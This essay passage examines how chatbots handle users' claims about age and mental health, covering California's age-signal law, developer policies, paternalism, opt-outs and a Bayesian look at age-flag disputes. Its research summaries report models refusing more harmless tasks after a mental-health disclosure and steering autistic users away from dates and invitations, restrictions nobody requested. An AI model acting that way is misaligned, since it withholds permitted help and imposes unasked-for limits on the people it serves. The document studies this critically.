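Britain is equally strict about claims to be an adult. Under the Online Safety Act, merely asking users to declare their age does not count as age verification or age estimation. In January 2025 Ofcom, the British regulator, published guidance that requires certain services, including pornography sites, to use "highly effective" age checks. Under the guidance, a method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Self-declaration can't meet this standard, but photo ID, facial age estimation and credit card checks can.

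California has gone the other way. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, passed as AB 1043 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, builds a whole system on an age that someone states when setting up a device. The state amended the Act in September 2026, before it had come into force. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text, under which the system works like this:

1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's main user. The account holder who answers must be an adult or, if the main user is under 18, that user's parent or guardian.
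2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads and launches an app, its developer must request this bracket, which the Act calls a signal.
4. The law then deems the developer to know the user's age range, even if the developer wilfully ignores the signal.

Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains that the operating system passes on an age range based solely on what the account holder stated. Nobody has to check that statement, so a 14-year-old who sets up his own phone can enter any birth year, although the law assumes that a parent is entering it.

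A California Assembly committee analysis shows that the original Act defined a "user" as a child under 18. That definition fitted awkwardly with the Act's bracket for adults, and the amendment deletes it. The amendment also covers conflicting evidence, requiring developers to treat the signal as the "primary indicator" of age unless they hold "clear and convincing" internal information that it is wrong, in which case they must go by that information. One example of such information in the Act is an age that an account holder has given the developer for the user of a subaccount. A parent's statement to an app, which may itself be unverified, can therefore outweigh the statement made at set-up.

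The Act seems to cover phone apps such as ChatGPT's, and it could help the subscriber. If he entered his age as 34 on his phone, ChatGPT would receive a signal that he was an adult. Chatting at two in the morning does not seem to be clear and convincing evidence that he wasn't. But the Act governs how developers determine someone's age, and it may not stop a company from choosing to apply teen limits to an adult. The penalties are up to 2,500 dollars per affected child for a negligent violation and 7,500 for an intentional one. The subscriber would have a strong argument to make to OpenAI, but he could not sue under the Act because only the state's Attorney General can.

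The European approach reflects regulators' concern that a determined 15-year-old could get past a weak check and onto a gambling site. California's approach gives every app the same signal of a user's stated age, which makes it hard for companies to claim they didn't know it, and doesn't require anyone to upload a passport. It also limits what companies may do with the signal and forbids them to prompt users to change their stated age. For chatbots, which most adults use for nothing riskier than a frank conversation, a stated age seems a reasonable starting point. A service could still ask for proof of age before offering the few features that would seriously harm a child.

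### What developers tell their models

Little law covers users' claims about themselves, except claims about age, and much depends on the instructions that developers give their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A request not to discuss diets adjusts a default. A claim to be a nurse or a police officer may change how a model interprets a question, but it can't lift a root-level rule.

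In December 2025 OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes them as giving priority to prevention, transparency and early intervention, while the rest of the specification continues to apply to everyone. The age category on an account now affects how ChatGPT talks to the user as well as which features it offers, so a mistake about age matters more.

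The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 comes close to stating the common rule. Under it, Claude should scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. When there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers, but it should not make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. This is better for the subscriber than a policy of treating every user whose age is in doubt as a teenager.

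The constitution also recognises that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It suggests imagining everyone who would plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response across the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, and should help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer.

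This is the cost argument again, and it is a sensible way to handle strangers, but it has an odd consequence for the widow. When she writes "I'm not suicidal", the model considers what sort of people write that sentence, so it treats her statement as evidence about a group before treating it as her own testimony. She can counter this by being specific, because many kinds of people write "I'm fine" but far fewer give an explanation as particular as hers about cooking for one. The more she explains, the smaller the group becomes, until the best response for the group is close to the best response for her. A model that gave the same answer to "I'm fine" and to her detailed explanation would be misapplying the method.

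### What happens when users disclose

People who tell a chatbot about a mental health condition presumably hope for better help. Researchers have begun to test whether they get it, usually by sending a model the same request with and without the disclosure.

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as search. One part of the experiment used harmless versions of the 176 tasks in a benchmark designed to test misuse. Each model tried them with no information about the user, then with a short bio of a project coordinator who likes films and sometimes travels, and then with the same bio plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Three of Anthropic's models refused harmless tasks at these rates:

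| Model | No bio | Ordinary bio | Bio and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Opus 4.5 refused 14 more of the 176 tasks after the disclosure than after the ordinary bio. Some models also performed worse. GPT-5.2's average score on the harmless tasks fell from 62.3% with no bio to 55.7% with the ordinary bio and 51.9% with the disclosure.

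The disclosure explains only part of these changes. For Opus 4.5, a bio about films and travel raised refusals by about ten percentage points, and the health sentence added about eight. Yildirim calls the disclosure's added effect modest and notes that it wasn't always statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The harmless tasks also closely resembled malicious ones, so the models probably had more reason for suspicion than with a typical request. Still, the health sentence was irrelevant to the tasks, and a fair agent should have ignored it.

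Yildirim suggests that the models, or safety software around them, may treat the sentence as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious. The sentence might also trigger a keyword filter, or the bio might distract the model from its instructions. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. This suggests that the effect is specific to mental health, though it doesn't show that stigma is the cause.

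Outright refusal seems to be less of a problem when people ask for advice. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) posed 50 mental health questions in three ways: as originally written, with the user described as straight, and with the user described as LGBTQIA+. None of the 150 answers was a refusal, but 39 mentioned the user's identity when the user was LGBTQIA+, compared with two when the user was straight. Being gay is not a vulnerability, and some of those users may have wanted the answer to take it into account. Still, the imbalance shows that a model can treat a passing remark as the explanation for someone's troubles.

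Disclosing a condition can also greatly change the advice a user receives. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examined 345,000 responses from six models to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?", based on 12 stereotypes about autistic people. In one question, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining such invitations 15.5% of the time when the user hadn't mentioned autism, and 74.4% of the time when the user had. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most of the models also steered users who disclosed autism away from confrontations, new experiences and dates.

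A difference in advice isn't necessarily a fault, because some autistic people do find a noisy bar exhausting. To find out why the advice changed, Wohn and colleagues also tried prompts in which the user stated the stereotyped trait directly, such as having poor social skills, or its opposite. These statements significantly changed the advice in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype, compared with 36 of 72 for mentioning autism. The two kinds of change often differed, particularly on dating and confrontation, where the trait didn't explain the effect of mentioning autism well. A user who writes "parties wear me out" therefore gives the model more definite information than one who writes "I'm autistic".

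Eleven autistic adults who looked at examples of the results disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the caution and didn't want advice that might push her into burnout. A third summed up the complaint as "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Several judged the advice less harshly after reading the reasons the model gave, which were often about comfort rather than incapacity. The advice may have been better than it first looked, or models may be good at making biased advice sound considerate.

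All six models were fairly old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may do better. But the woman in recovery has reason to worry about a similar effect. She asked a chatbot to avoid diets, and it might also start advising her to skip dinner with friends, a restriction she never requested.

There is less evidence that disclosing a condition gets users better help. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared safety scores for health and financial advice when the evaluation took account of the user's circumstances and when it didn't. For moderately vulnerable users, health advice scored about one point lower on a seven-point scale when the evaluation considered their circumstances. Adding more of those circumstances to the prompts made little difference to the scores. It also made no significant difference whether the prompts gave the most relevant facts first or the facts users said they were most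 likely to mention.

*Safe for Whom?* and Yildirim's experiment used different models and tasks, so their results can't be combined into one finding. Together, though, they raise the possibility that models overreact to irrelevant health labels and underuse personal details that matter.

People who clearly state that they are having suicidal thoughts may be more likely to get an answer, but not necessarily a good one. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested eight models on messages from three collections of posts about suicide and self-harm. Refusals were concentrated in a few models, including Phi-4-mini, a small model that refused between 20.9% and 28.4% of the time. Risky answers were much more widespread. On posts from Reddit, between 17.8% and 63.9% of responses were rated risky on the researchers' scale, depending on the model. Explicitly labelling a message as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts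 made the models more willing to engage, but could make other problems worse, especially inaccurate information.

A refusal that comes straight after a confession can also do more harm than a percentage suggests. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and Qian (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, drawn from people who use chatbots for mental health support and from mental health professionals. They argue that users experience a refusal in several stages, from what they expected beforehand to how the chatbot words the refusal, where it sends them for help and what they do next. Someone who has just said "I haven't told anyone else this" may take even a polite refusal as a reason not to tell anyone again.

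None of these experiments followed users to see whether disclosing left them better or worse off, but they undermine the idea that a service can accept declarations of weakness with almost no downside. The woman in recovery can easily withdraw a request about diets, but she may never notice that the chatbot has also become less likely to help with her job applications. Designers need to include these side effects when they weigh the downsides of accepting such a declaration, and can best reduce them by doing only what the user asked.

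### The words users are allowed

A service can let people describe themselves in their own words or choose from a list of preset options. A user writing freely can say "No calorie counts, but I do need a cake recipe for my son's birthday", which a preset list is unlikely to include. However, the model has to interpret the request and may apply it inconsistently. A preset option such as "Reduce sensitive content" is easier to find, test and turn off, but it covers only what its designers anticipated.

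Lists can also limit what a service can understand. Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, uses the term epistemic calcification for the way AI systems can leave people stuck in fixed frameworks for understanding the world. In healthcare this leads to what the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls contributory injustice. Unlike a victim of hermeneutical injustice, the person wronged has good concepts for her experience, but people with more power keep using their own.

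Suppose the widow sometimes hears her husband's voice in the kitchen. Many bereaved people report something like this, and she may find it comforting. A sign-up form that offers "depression", "anxiety", "psychosis" and "none of these" gives her no accurate answer. Ticking "psychosis" would give the service a false picture of her, and ticking "none of these" would give it no information about her experience. A free-text box solves the problem only if the service keeps her explanation in her own words, instead of using software to file it under "psychosis" anyway.

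Hardalupas concludes that people must be able to contest both an AI system and the ideas about knowledge it is based on. For a chatbot company, that would mean letting users challenge the categories as well as how they are classified. The widow could successfully dispute being placed under "psychosis" and still have no way to object that the category was the wrong one for grief.

Companies need categories to count wrong flags, compare groups and make a safeguard behave predictably. But a company can keep a user's own words beside the category it chose, show her both, and let her correct the category. It can also read a sample of the answers that fit no category, and change the list when many people are trying to say the same thing.

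*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for companion chatbots that role-play fictional characters, tries to use categories without diagnosing anyone. The researchers interviewed 16 users of such chatbots, then followed 102 users for 14 days. For the first seven days, these users talked to characters on a platform the researchers had built. The researchers used questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety to divide the participants into a healthy group and three vulnerable ones. The vulnerable groups tended to get short-term relief while chatting, but their moods were less stable, and in some cases their depressive symptoms later got worse. Romantic characters had a negative effect on the group with several problems at once.

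Deng and colleagues argue that platforms already adapt to age and should adapt to vulnerability too, but without demanding proof of it or keeping lasting psychological profiles. One of their suggestions is "user-selected motivation categories at onboarding". A new user would state why he had come, and the platform could then show him fewer high-risk characters and more mentors or supportive friends without having to classify him as depressed.

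Asking users to state their motives respects them more than silent profiling does, because they choose what to reveal. People can also say "I want company in the evenings" without shame. But Deng and colleagues formed their groups from questionnaire scores, so their results don't show that stated motives would pick out the same people. A lonely man might choose "creative writing" because it sounds better, or because he has guessed that "company" would hide the romantic characters. If he hasn't guessed this, the platform is steering him using an answer whose consequences he doesn't know, so the form should tell him what each choice changes.

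### How long a declaration should last

Another weakness of the sign-up question is that people answer it only once. Someone who joins for fun in January may be relying on the chatbot by June. Deng and colleagues also observed some harms that appeared only after people had stopped chatting.

Users' declarations, like a system's own flags, go out of date at different speeds. "I'm 16" stops being true within a year, but recovery from an eating disorder has no fixed end. If a service deleted the woman's request to avoid talking about diets after a month, it might show her a calorie table in a bad week, but if it kept the request permanently, it might still be treating her as a patient in ten years. It seems best to keep the request until she changes it and remind her occasionally that it is there. The reminder should appear in her settings or in a message that doesn't mention diets, because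 a chatbot that asked whether she still wanted to avoid the subject would be raising it.

What the service stores matters as much as how long it stores it. Yildirim put the health sentence in a prompt to imitate what an agent might remember about a user, and some models carried it into tasks unrelated to health. A service that stores "has anorexia" may attach that label to every later request. If it instead stores "leave out calorie counts and weight-loss advice", it can keep its promise with much less material for a stereotype. The instruction also reveals less if someone else sees the screen, though a perceptive reader could still guess the condition.

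The woman must also be able to withdraw the declaration. Withdrawing it lowers her protection, so under the common rule the service could ask her to prove that she has recovered. She would then have been better off not declaring her condition, and other people in recovery would soon learn not to declare theirs. Someone who asked for a restriction that no one else required should be able to end it without proof. If she fears what she might do on a bad night, she could choose, when she makes the declaration, to have any change take effect the next morning.

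## Opting out of assessment or of safeguards

If the late-night subscriber's novel has a suicidal soldier in it, a helpline number may keep appearing under his drafts. He could dispute each message, or explain at the start of every chat that the soldier is fictional, but he would rather turn the messages off. He claims that this choice is his regardless of how the software classifies his writing, so his request doesn't require anyone to decide whether he is at risk.

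### Three things a user can refuse

A user can refuse assessment, storage of the result, or the safeguard that follows from it. A service can offer any of these options without the others.

A parent can turn off "Reduce sensitive content" for a linked teenager. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, this removes one safeguard, a content filter, but OpenAI still treats the account holder as a teenager. Its other teen limits may still apply.

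A user who refuses only storage would let the service check each message for signs of a crisis and respond, but not keep a record. The user would still see helpline numbers, but a remark from last month couldn't affect today's answer. The service would also be unable to notice a dependence that shows only over weeks.

A user who refuses assessment may still be subject to the safeguard. For example, a company that stopped estimating ages could give everyone the teen version.

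OpenAI lets users with eligible accounts opt out of age prediction if they complete the same Persona check as someone disputing an age flag. Opting out therefore replaces one disclosure with another, even for an adult whom the software classified correctly.

Someone who mainly dislikes having his age continually inferred from his habits may be happy with this arrangement. It doesn't help someone who wants to keep his age from OpenAI, because he has to disclose it more precisely than the company could have guessed it. A company could instead let users opt out without disclosing their age, by not running age prediction on anyone who accepts the teen version.

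### An adult's authority over his own risks

The usual argument for letting adults refuse a safeguard is that imposing it on them would be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will benefit that person.

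Chatbot safeguards meet these conditions to different degrees. Replacing the model a subscriber chose with a more cautious one interferes with that choice. Showing a helpline number under a reply barely interferes. It is closer to what Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call a nudge, such as a reminder or warning that leaves every option open. The condition about motive is hard to check from outside, since a company that fears lawsuits isn't acting only for the user's good.

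John Stuart Mill held that those who want to interfere with an adult of sound mind must justify doing so, but that with a child, the burden of proof falls on those who object to the interference. Flagging a user as a child therefore restricts content and also shifts the burden of proof to whoever objects to the restrictions.

The case for Mill's presumption is partly practical, since the subscriber knows what the interruptions do to his work and the company doesn't. But the case doesn't depend on his judging well. Mill thought a person's way of living was best "because it is his own mode", not because it was the best one available. Kantians go further and hold that overriding an adult's decision, however mistaken, treats him as a means to his own good. On either view, the subscriber loses something when the company overrules him, even if the number would have been useful that night.

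Campaigners for opt-outs tend to overlook a limit to this argument. An adult's right to decide which risks he takes doesn't oblige anyone to help him take them. A barman can refuse to serve a drunk customer without claiming any power over him, and a company can likewise decline to write certain things. But this reasoning only justifies safeguards that involve refusing help. A subscriber's own refusal should count most when the company does something to him, such as alerting his brother or tracking his mood from week to week.

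### Doubts about the choice itself

Mill's presumption protects adults of sound mind, and a crisis flag may be a reason to doubt that the flagged person is one. But if the flag alone defeated the presumption, only people to whom a safeguard didn't apply would be able to refuse it. When real crises are rare, most crisis flags can be wrong, so a flag seems to justify checking whether someone can decide for himself, but not assuming that he can't.

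The timing of a choice can also be a reason to give it less weight. A man who turns off crisis messages at three in the morning, hours after losing his job, may want them back on by noon.

Opting out may also hurt other people. If a father waives crisis messages on the family tablet, his 13-year-old daughter loses them too. Nor can anyone waive a safeguard against threats to someone else. This objection needs a limit because almost any suicide devastates other people. If their grief counts as harm to others, no adult has authority over serious risks to himself, and the presumption disappears. A company that relies on this objection should be able to point to a more definite harm, such as the daughter's loss of crisis messages.

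Philosophers handle the doubts about competence and timing by asking whether a choice is voluntary. In an example of Mill's, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist thinks stopping him anyway is sometimes permissible. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would let the state prevent someone from harming only himself in two situations: when his conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, and when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is.

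Neither view comes with a list of chatbot settings, but applying them gives roughly these results:

| Safeguard | On the soft view, an adult could | On the hard view, a company might |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | Turn it off while well, though it may return briefly if something new raises doubt | Keep it for everyone, because it costs users so little |
| More cautious model | Refuse it after learning what it changes | Insist on it for topics where a mistake could kill |
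| Limits on a romantic companion | Refuse them, unless the attachment has undermined the choice | Keep them if the attachment does enough damage |
| Alert to a relative | Refuse it in advance, subject to a short check in an emergency | Send it despite a calm and settled refusal |
| Teen protections | Refuse them once the service accepts that the user is an adult | Keep some of them for adults too |

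The encyclopedia also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, which matters for dependence. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes when the ends seem mistaken. Suppose a shy man talks to a companion chatbot to practise for real conversations, and he becomes shyer. A weak paternalist could step in because the chatbot is defeating his own aim. If another man prefers the chatbot's company in the evenings, only a strong paternalist could overrule him, by claiming to know better than he does what he should want.

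### What the Keep4o campaign asked for

Many users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, were in the second man's position, or said they were. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The dispute over safety routing began between the model's restoration and its retirement. The protesters gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

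Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with that hashtag, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them according to a written codebook. It first set aside posts too thin to interpret, such as a bare "exactly", which left 57,419. It then recorded whether each post asked for continued access to GPT-4o, and up to two further claims. It found at least one claim in 27,560 posts. The most relevant categories were these:

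| Claim | What counted | Posts | Share of posts with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | OpenAI owes users something definite, such as notice or an explanation | 12,748 | 46.3% |
| Access | OpenAI should keep or restore GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.1% |
| Opposition to interventions | OpenAI should stop or reverse changes such as routing, needless warnings or crisis-style replies | 5,746 | 20.8% |
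| Autonomy | Users should be able to choose, consent, refuse or opt out | 5,463 | 19.8% |
| Anti-stigmatisation | It is wrong to portray users as addicted, delusional or unstable | 3,563 | 12.9% |

Wu also coded the reasons people gave. In the autonomy posts, where people demanded a choice, half appealed to users' rights and fair treatment, and only about one in ten to a trusted bond with the model. In the posts against stigma, where people objected to the labels, 38% appealed to such a bond.

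The autonomy figure overstates the demand for opting out of safeguards, because the category also includes complaints about the model's retirement. The percentages are of posts, not people, and the average account posted almost ten times. People who use a campaign's hashtag are also not typical users. Wu has published only interim checks on the coding of reasons, and none yet on the coding of claims. The counts are decent evidence of what the campaigners wanted, but not of how many ChatGPT users want the same.

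In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one paying user asked for an opt-out or a way to lock a chat to the chosen model. The user complained that even a question about politics at an imaginary company had triggered a switch. The user also suspected a bug, in which case the remedy would be to fix it.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found two main sources of resistance to the loss of GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, and others grieved for it as a companion. Lai's analysis also suggests that taking away the choice turned these private grievances into protests about procedure and autonomy. If so, OpenAI might have avoided some of the anger by offering a choice, even to users who would have ended up with the new model.

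A sceptic can reply that the campaign is itself a symptom of dependence, as is asking to opt out of a safeguard against dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to fight its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. The paper also cites research on companion chatbots that supports interpreting the campaign as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

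This is a better argument than the one that treats a denial of suicidal thoughts as a symptom. People who are attached to a model surely ask to keep it more often than people who aren't, so the request is some evidence of attachment. But attachment doesn't make someone incapable of deciding. A man who loves his local pub can still competently oppose its closure, and he may be right that the replacement is worse. To override a user's request on the weak paternalist's terms, a company would have to show that the attachment is keeping the user from something they want for themselves, such as more time with friends. The small share of autonomy posts that mention a bond doesn't refute the sceptic, because people may choose their most respectable argument when they post in public.

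### Making it slower to leave than to enter

A service can let people opt out, but with enough delay that they don't do so because of one bad night. Gambling regulators have long experience with this through self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask to be barred.

GAMSTOP runs a self-exclusion scheme for online gambling in the UK. According to GAMSTOP's *History*, it works like this:

1. The gambler enters his details online and chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years.
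2. GAMSTOP verifies his identity, which takes a few minutes.
3. He can't lift the exclusion during the minimum period, whatever he says.
4. When the period ends, the exclusion stays in place until he phones to ask for its removal and goes through a further process.

GAMSTOP's *Can I self exclude for more than five years* says that an exclusion lapses seven years after the minimum period if the gambler never gets in touch. Since December 2024, gamblers have also been able to choose five years with automatic renewal, which they can turn off only during the last six months of a period. Anyone who misses that window is excluded for another five years. GAMSTOP's *Privacy Policy* allows up to four renewals, so a decision that takes a few minutes can exclude someone for 25 years.

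Some evidence suggests that exclusion helps. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss study, cites reviews that found reductions in gambling, and says exclusion can help people regain control. Exclusion may not explain all of the reduction, because people tend to exclude themselves when things are at their worst and they are most determined to stop. Some would have cut down without it.

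Exclusion also covers only some of the places where people can gamble. In 2019 Sweden introduced Spelpaus, a national scheme covering all licensed gambling. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) found that 7% of 997 online gamblers surveyed the following year had ever excluded themselves. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports that many gamblers breach their exclusion, typically through online services outside the jurisdiction it covers. Chatbot users can similarly switch to models with no safeguards, and a long wait gives them a reason to do so.

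GAMSTOP's rules can't simply be copied for crisis messages. The gambler asked to be locked out, so the lock enforces his earlier decision against a later one, which even a soft paternalist can accept. The novelist never asked for helpline numbers, so making him wait six months to remove them would impose GAMSTOP's restriction without the consent that justifies it. A one-day delay is easier to defend as a way to check that he means it.

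A gentler option is to let a waiver lapse after, say, six months unless the user renews it, which gives him a regular chance to reconsider without anyone questioning his judgement. GAMSTOP's protection, by contrast, continues if the gambler does nothing. In both schemes, a person who forgets to act ends up with more protection, which is the safer mistake when the protection is mild. Partial opt-outs reduce the stakes further. The novelist could drop the numbers and keep the alert to his brother, or waive both only in the chats where he writes fiction.

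IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature takes effect only after the chosen contact accepts an invitation, which they must do within a week. OpenAI lets users remove the contact at any time. This protects a user who has come to fear their contact, but it also means that a user who learns an alert may be coming can try to remove the contact first.

No single rule suits both of them, but each could choose a rule in advance. When the novelist names his brother, the service could ask whether a later removal should take effect at once or after a day. Psychiatrists call this kind of instruction a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. People can also limit in advance what others do for them, with instructions such as "never contact my father".

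### A waiver made in March

Suppose a service offers the novelist a waiver along these lines. In March, when he is well and halfway through the soldier's chapter, he opts out of being shown helpline numbers and of being switched to a more cautious model. The service tells him that it will keep checking his messages, and that the waiver doesn't cover alerts to his brother and will expire in six months. The waiver takes effect the next morning, and he renews it in September.

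In November his partner leaves him. At two in the morning, in the chat where he has been drafting the novel, he writes that he has decided to end his life tonight.

If he had opted out of assessment in March, no software would be checking for that sentence, and the chatbot might reply as though the soldier had said it. He only wanted to write without interruptions, which didn't require opting out of assessment. A service should first offer an opt-out from interruptions alone, and explain what he would lose by opting out of assessment as well.

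Because he waived only the messages, the service can still detect the sentence, but it can't reliably tell whether he means himself or the soldier. It should ask him directly, once. If he says the soldier and the passage fits the manuscript, it should go back to helping with the chapter. The waiver would be worthless if every mention of death suspended it, so the service needs a higher threshold for him than for users who have waived nothing, though a first-person statement of a plan for tonight would meet it.

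Suppose he answers that he means himself, and that he expects the service to respect his choice to turn these messages off. His waiver doesn't settle the question, because in March he was refusing phone numbers under his fiction and wasn't deciding about a night like this one. A soft paternalist would treat him like the man at the bridge. The service would give him the number, keep talking to him, warn him that it may contact his brother, and ask a trained person to review the conversation immediately. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI aims to complete such reviews in under an hour.

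A hard paternalist would do the same things as a soft one. They would disagree only if someone had talked with the user at length and concluded that his decision was clear-headed and settled. Neither a chatbot nor a reviewer with a transcript can establish that at two in the morning, so the company can act without first deciding which theory is right.

The case would be harder if he had written in March, "If I'm ever suicidal, don't contact my brother. Last time he made things much worse." He would have written this while he was well, for exactly such a night, and based it on something he knew and the company didn't. On the soft view, the company would have a strong reason to respect it. If the company ignored it, he would have the same complaint as psychiatric patients whose advance directives were overridden by staff. The company could follow his instruction and still give him the number,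 keep the conversation open and offer him a trained person to talk to. It could offer more if the form in March had also asked whom he would want contacted instead.

By the weekend he is staying with a friend and wants to get back to the novel. The service can reasonably suspend the waiver for a week or two, provided it tells him and gives the date the waiver will return. If he lost the waiver permanently over one honest sentence, he would have a reason not to be honest again. The service could also suggest that he keep the novel in a separate chat, which would make it easier to tell the soldier's lines from his own.

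## When protected people use the remedies to escape protection

A 16-year-old who wants ChatGPT's adult version can write "I'm 19", and a man who has planned his suicide can write "I'm fine". Both would be misusing remedies meant for people the service has flagged by mistake. A service can't reserve those remedies for the wrongly flagged, because it wouldn't have flagged them if it knew who they were. It has to offer the same remedies to everyone it flags and rely on the wrongly flagged and the correctly flagged using them at different rates.

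If nine in ten wrongly flagged adults would click a button marked "I'm an adult", and nine in ten flagged minors would too, the click is worthless as evidence of age. Releasing everyone who clicks would be like releasing nine-tenths of the flagged accounts at random. If only one in ten of the minors would click, the same button would separate adults from minors quite well, even though nobody had verified their ages.

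### How well a remedy separates people

Bayes's rule turns this into a calculation, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If a service has wrongly flagged one adult for every two minors it has rightly flagged, the odds that a flagged user is an adult are 1 to 2, or 0.5. Among the users who get through a remedy, the odds become

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before anyone uses the remedy. The likelihood ratio is the share of wrongly flagged users who get through, divided by the share of rightly flagged users who do. If both groups click the button equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.5. If 90% of adults and 10% of minors click it, the ratio is 9 and the odds rise to 4.5, or nine adults for every two minors.

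Because the ratio describes groups, a 19-year-old who states his age honestly can still get little credit for it if many 16-year-olds also say they are 19. The ratio falls as minors learn which answer works. It rises when a remedy requires something that is easy for an honest user and hard for a liar, such as showing a passport, since a 16-year-old's own passport would reveal that he is a minor.

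A company can't use a ratio measured for one kind of claim to discount another kind. Even if many minors lie about their age, that is no reason to doubt what a bereaved woman says about her state of mind.

### Two ways out of an age flag

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and minors hold 10% of them, roughly the proportion on ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts ChatGPT's under-18 users at about 100 million a week. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product test by an arm of Common Sense Media, cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion total weekly users.

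Suppose also that the software flags 88% of minors, in line with a miss rate reported for ChatGPT, and 5% of adults, an invented figure. It then flags 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults. The prior odds that a flagged user is an adult are 45 to 88, or about 0.51.

The service could release anyone who claims to be an adult, or only those who pass an identity check. The shares in the first two rows of this table are also invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

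| | Self-declaration | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged adults who get through (assumed) | 90% | 50% |
| Flagged minors who get through (assumed) | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 10 |
| Adults released | 40,500 | 22,500 |
| Minors released | 52,800 | 4,400 |
| Adults per minor among those released | 0.77 | 5.1 |
| Adults left in the teen version | 4,500 | 22,500 |

Self-declaration releases more minors than adults because almost twice as many minors are flagged, even though a flagged adult is more likely to use it. The identity check releases about five adults for every minor, but half of the wrongly flagged adults stay flagged because they have no ID, give up halfway or won't send a selfie to a stranger.

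Moving from the identity check to self-declaration would release another 18,000 adults and 48,400 minors from the restrictions. Self-declaration is therefore better only if restricting an adult is more than about 2.7 times as bad as releasing a minor (48,400 ÷ 18,000). Hardly anyone would accept that for erotic roleplay, but it is more reasonable for a limit that does little for a 17-year-old and stops an adult from finishing a novel. OpenAI chose the identity check, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company admitting that this compromises adults' privacy and calling it "a worthy tradeoff".

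By the same calculation, the identity check can also do more harm than good. If releasing a minor is ten times as bad as restricting an adult, releasing 4,400 minors does as much harm as restricting 44,000 adults, and the check frees only 22,500 adults. A service that accepted this weighting would do better to offer no way out unless it could get the share of flagged minors who pass the check below about 2.6%. Whether the check is worth having may therefore depend on a difference of two or three percentage points in that share, which OpenAI's help page on age prediction doesn't give.

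A more accurate detector makes the remedy look worse. If the software wrongly flagged only 1% of adults, it would flag 9,000 adults instead of 45,000. The identity check would then release 4,500 adults and, as before, 4,400 minors. A manager who saw that nearly half of the successful disputes came from minors might conclude that children had found a way round the check, although the only change was that fewer adults needed it.

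In the example, the software also misses 12,000 minors, who get the adult version without disputing anything. That is nearly three times as many as the identity check releases, so most of the problem would remain even if the check were perfect.

### What is known about the error rates

The 12% miss rate comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder describes it as the share of minors whom OpenAI's software "at times" took for adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites the same number from the same report, so the two accounts are one piece of evidence. Neither account specifies which version of the software made these errors or how readily it was set to flag people.

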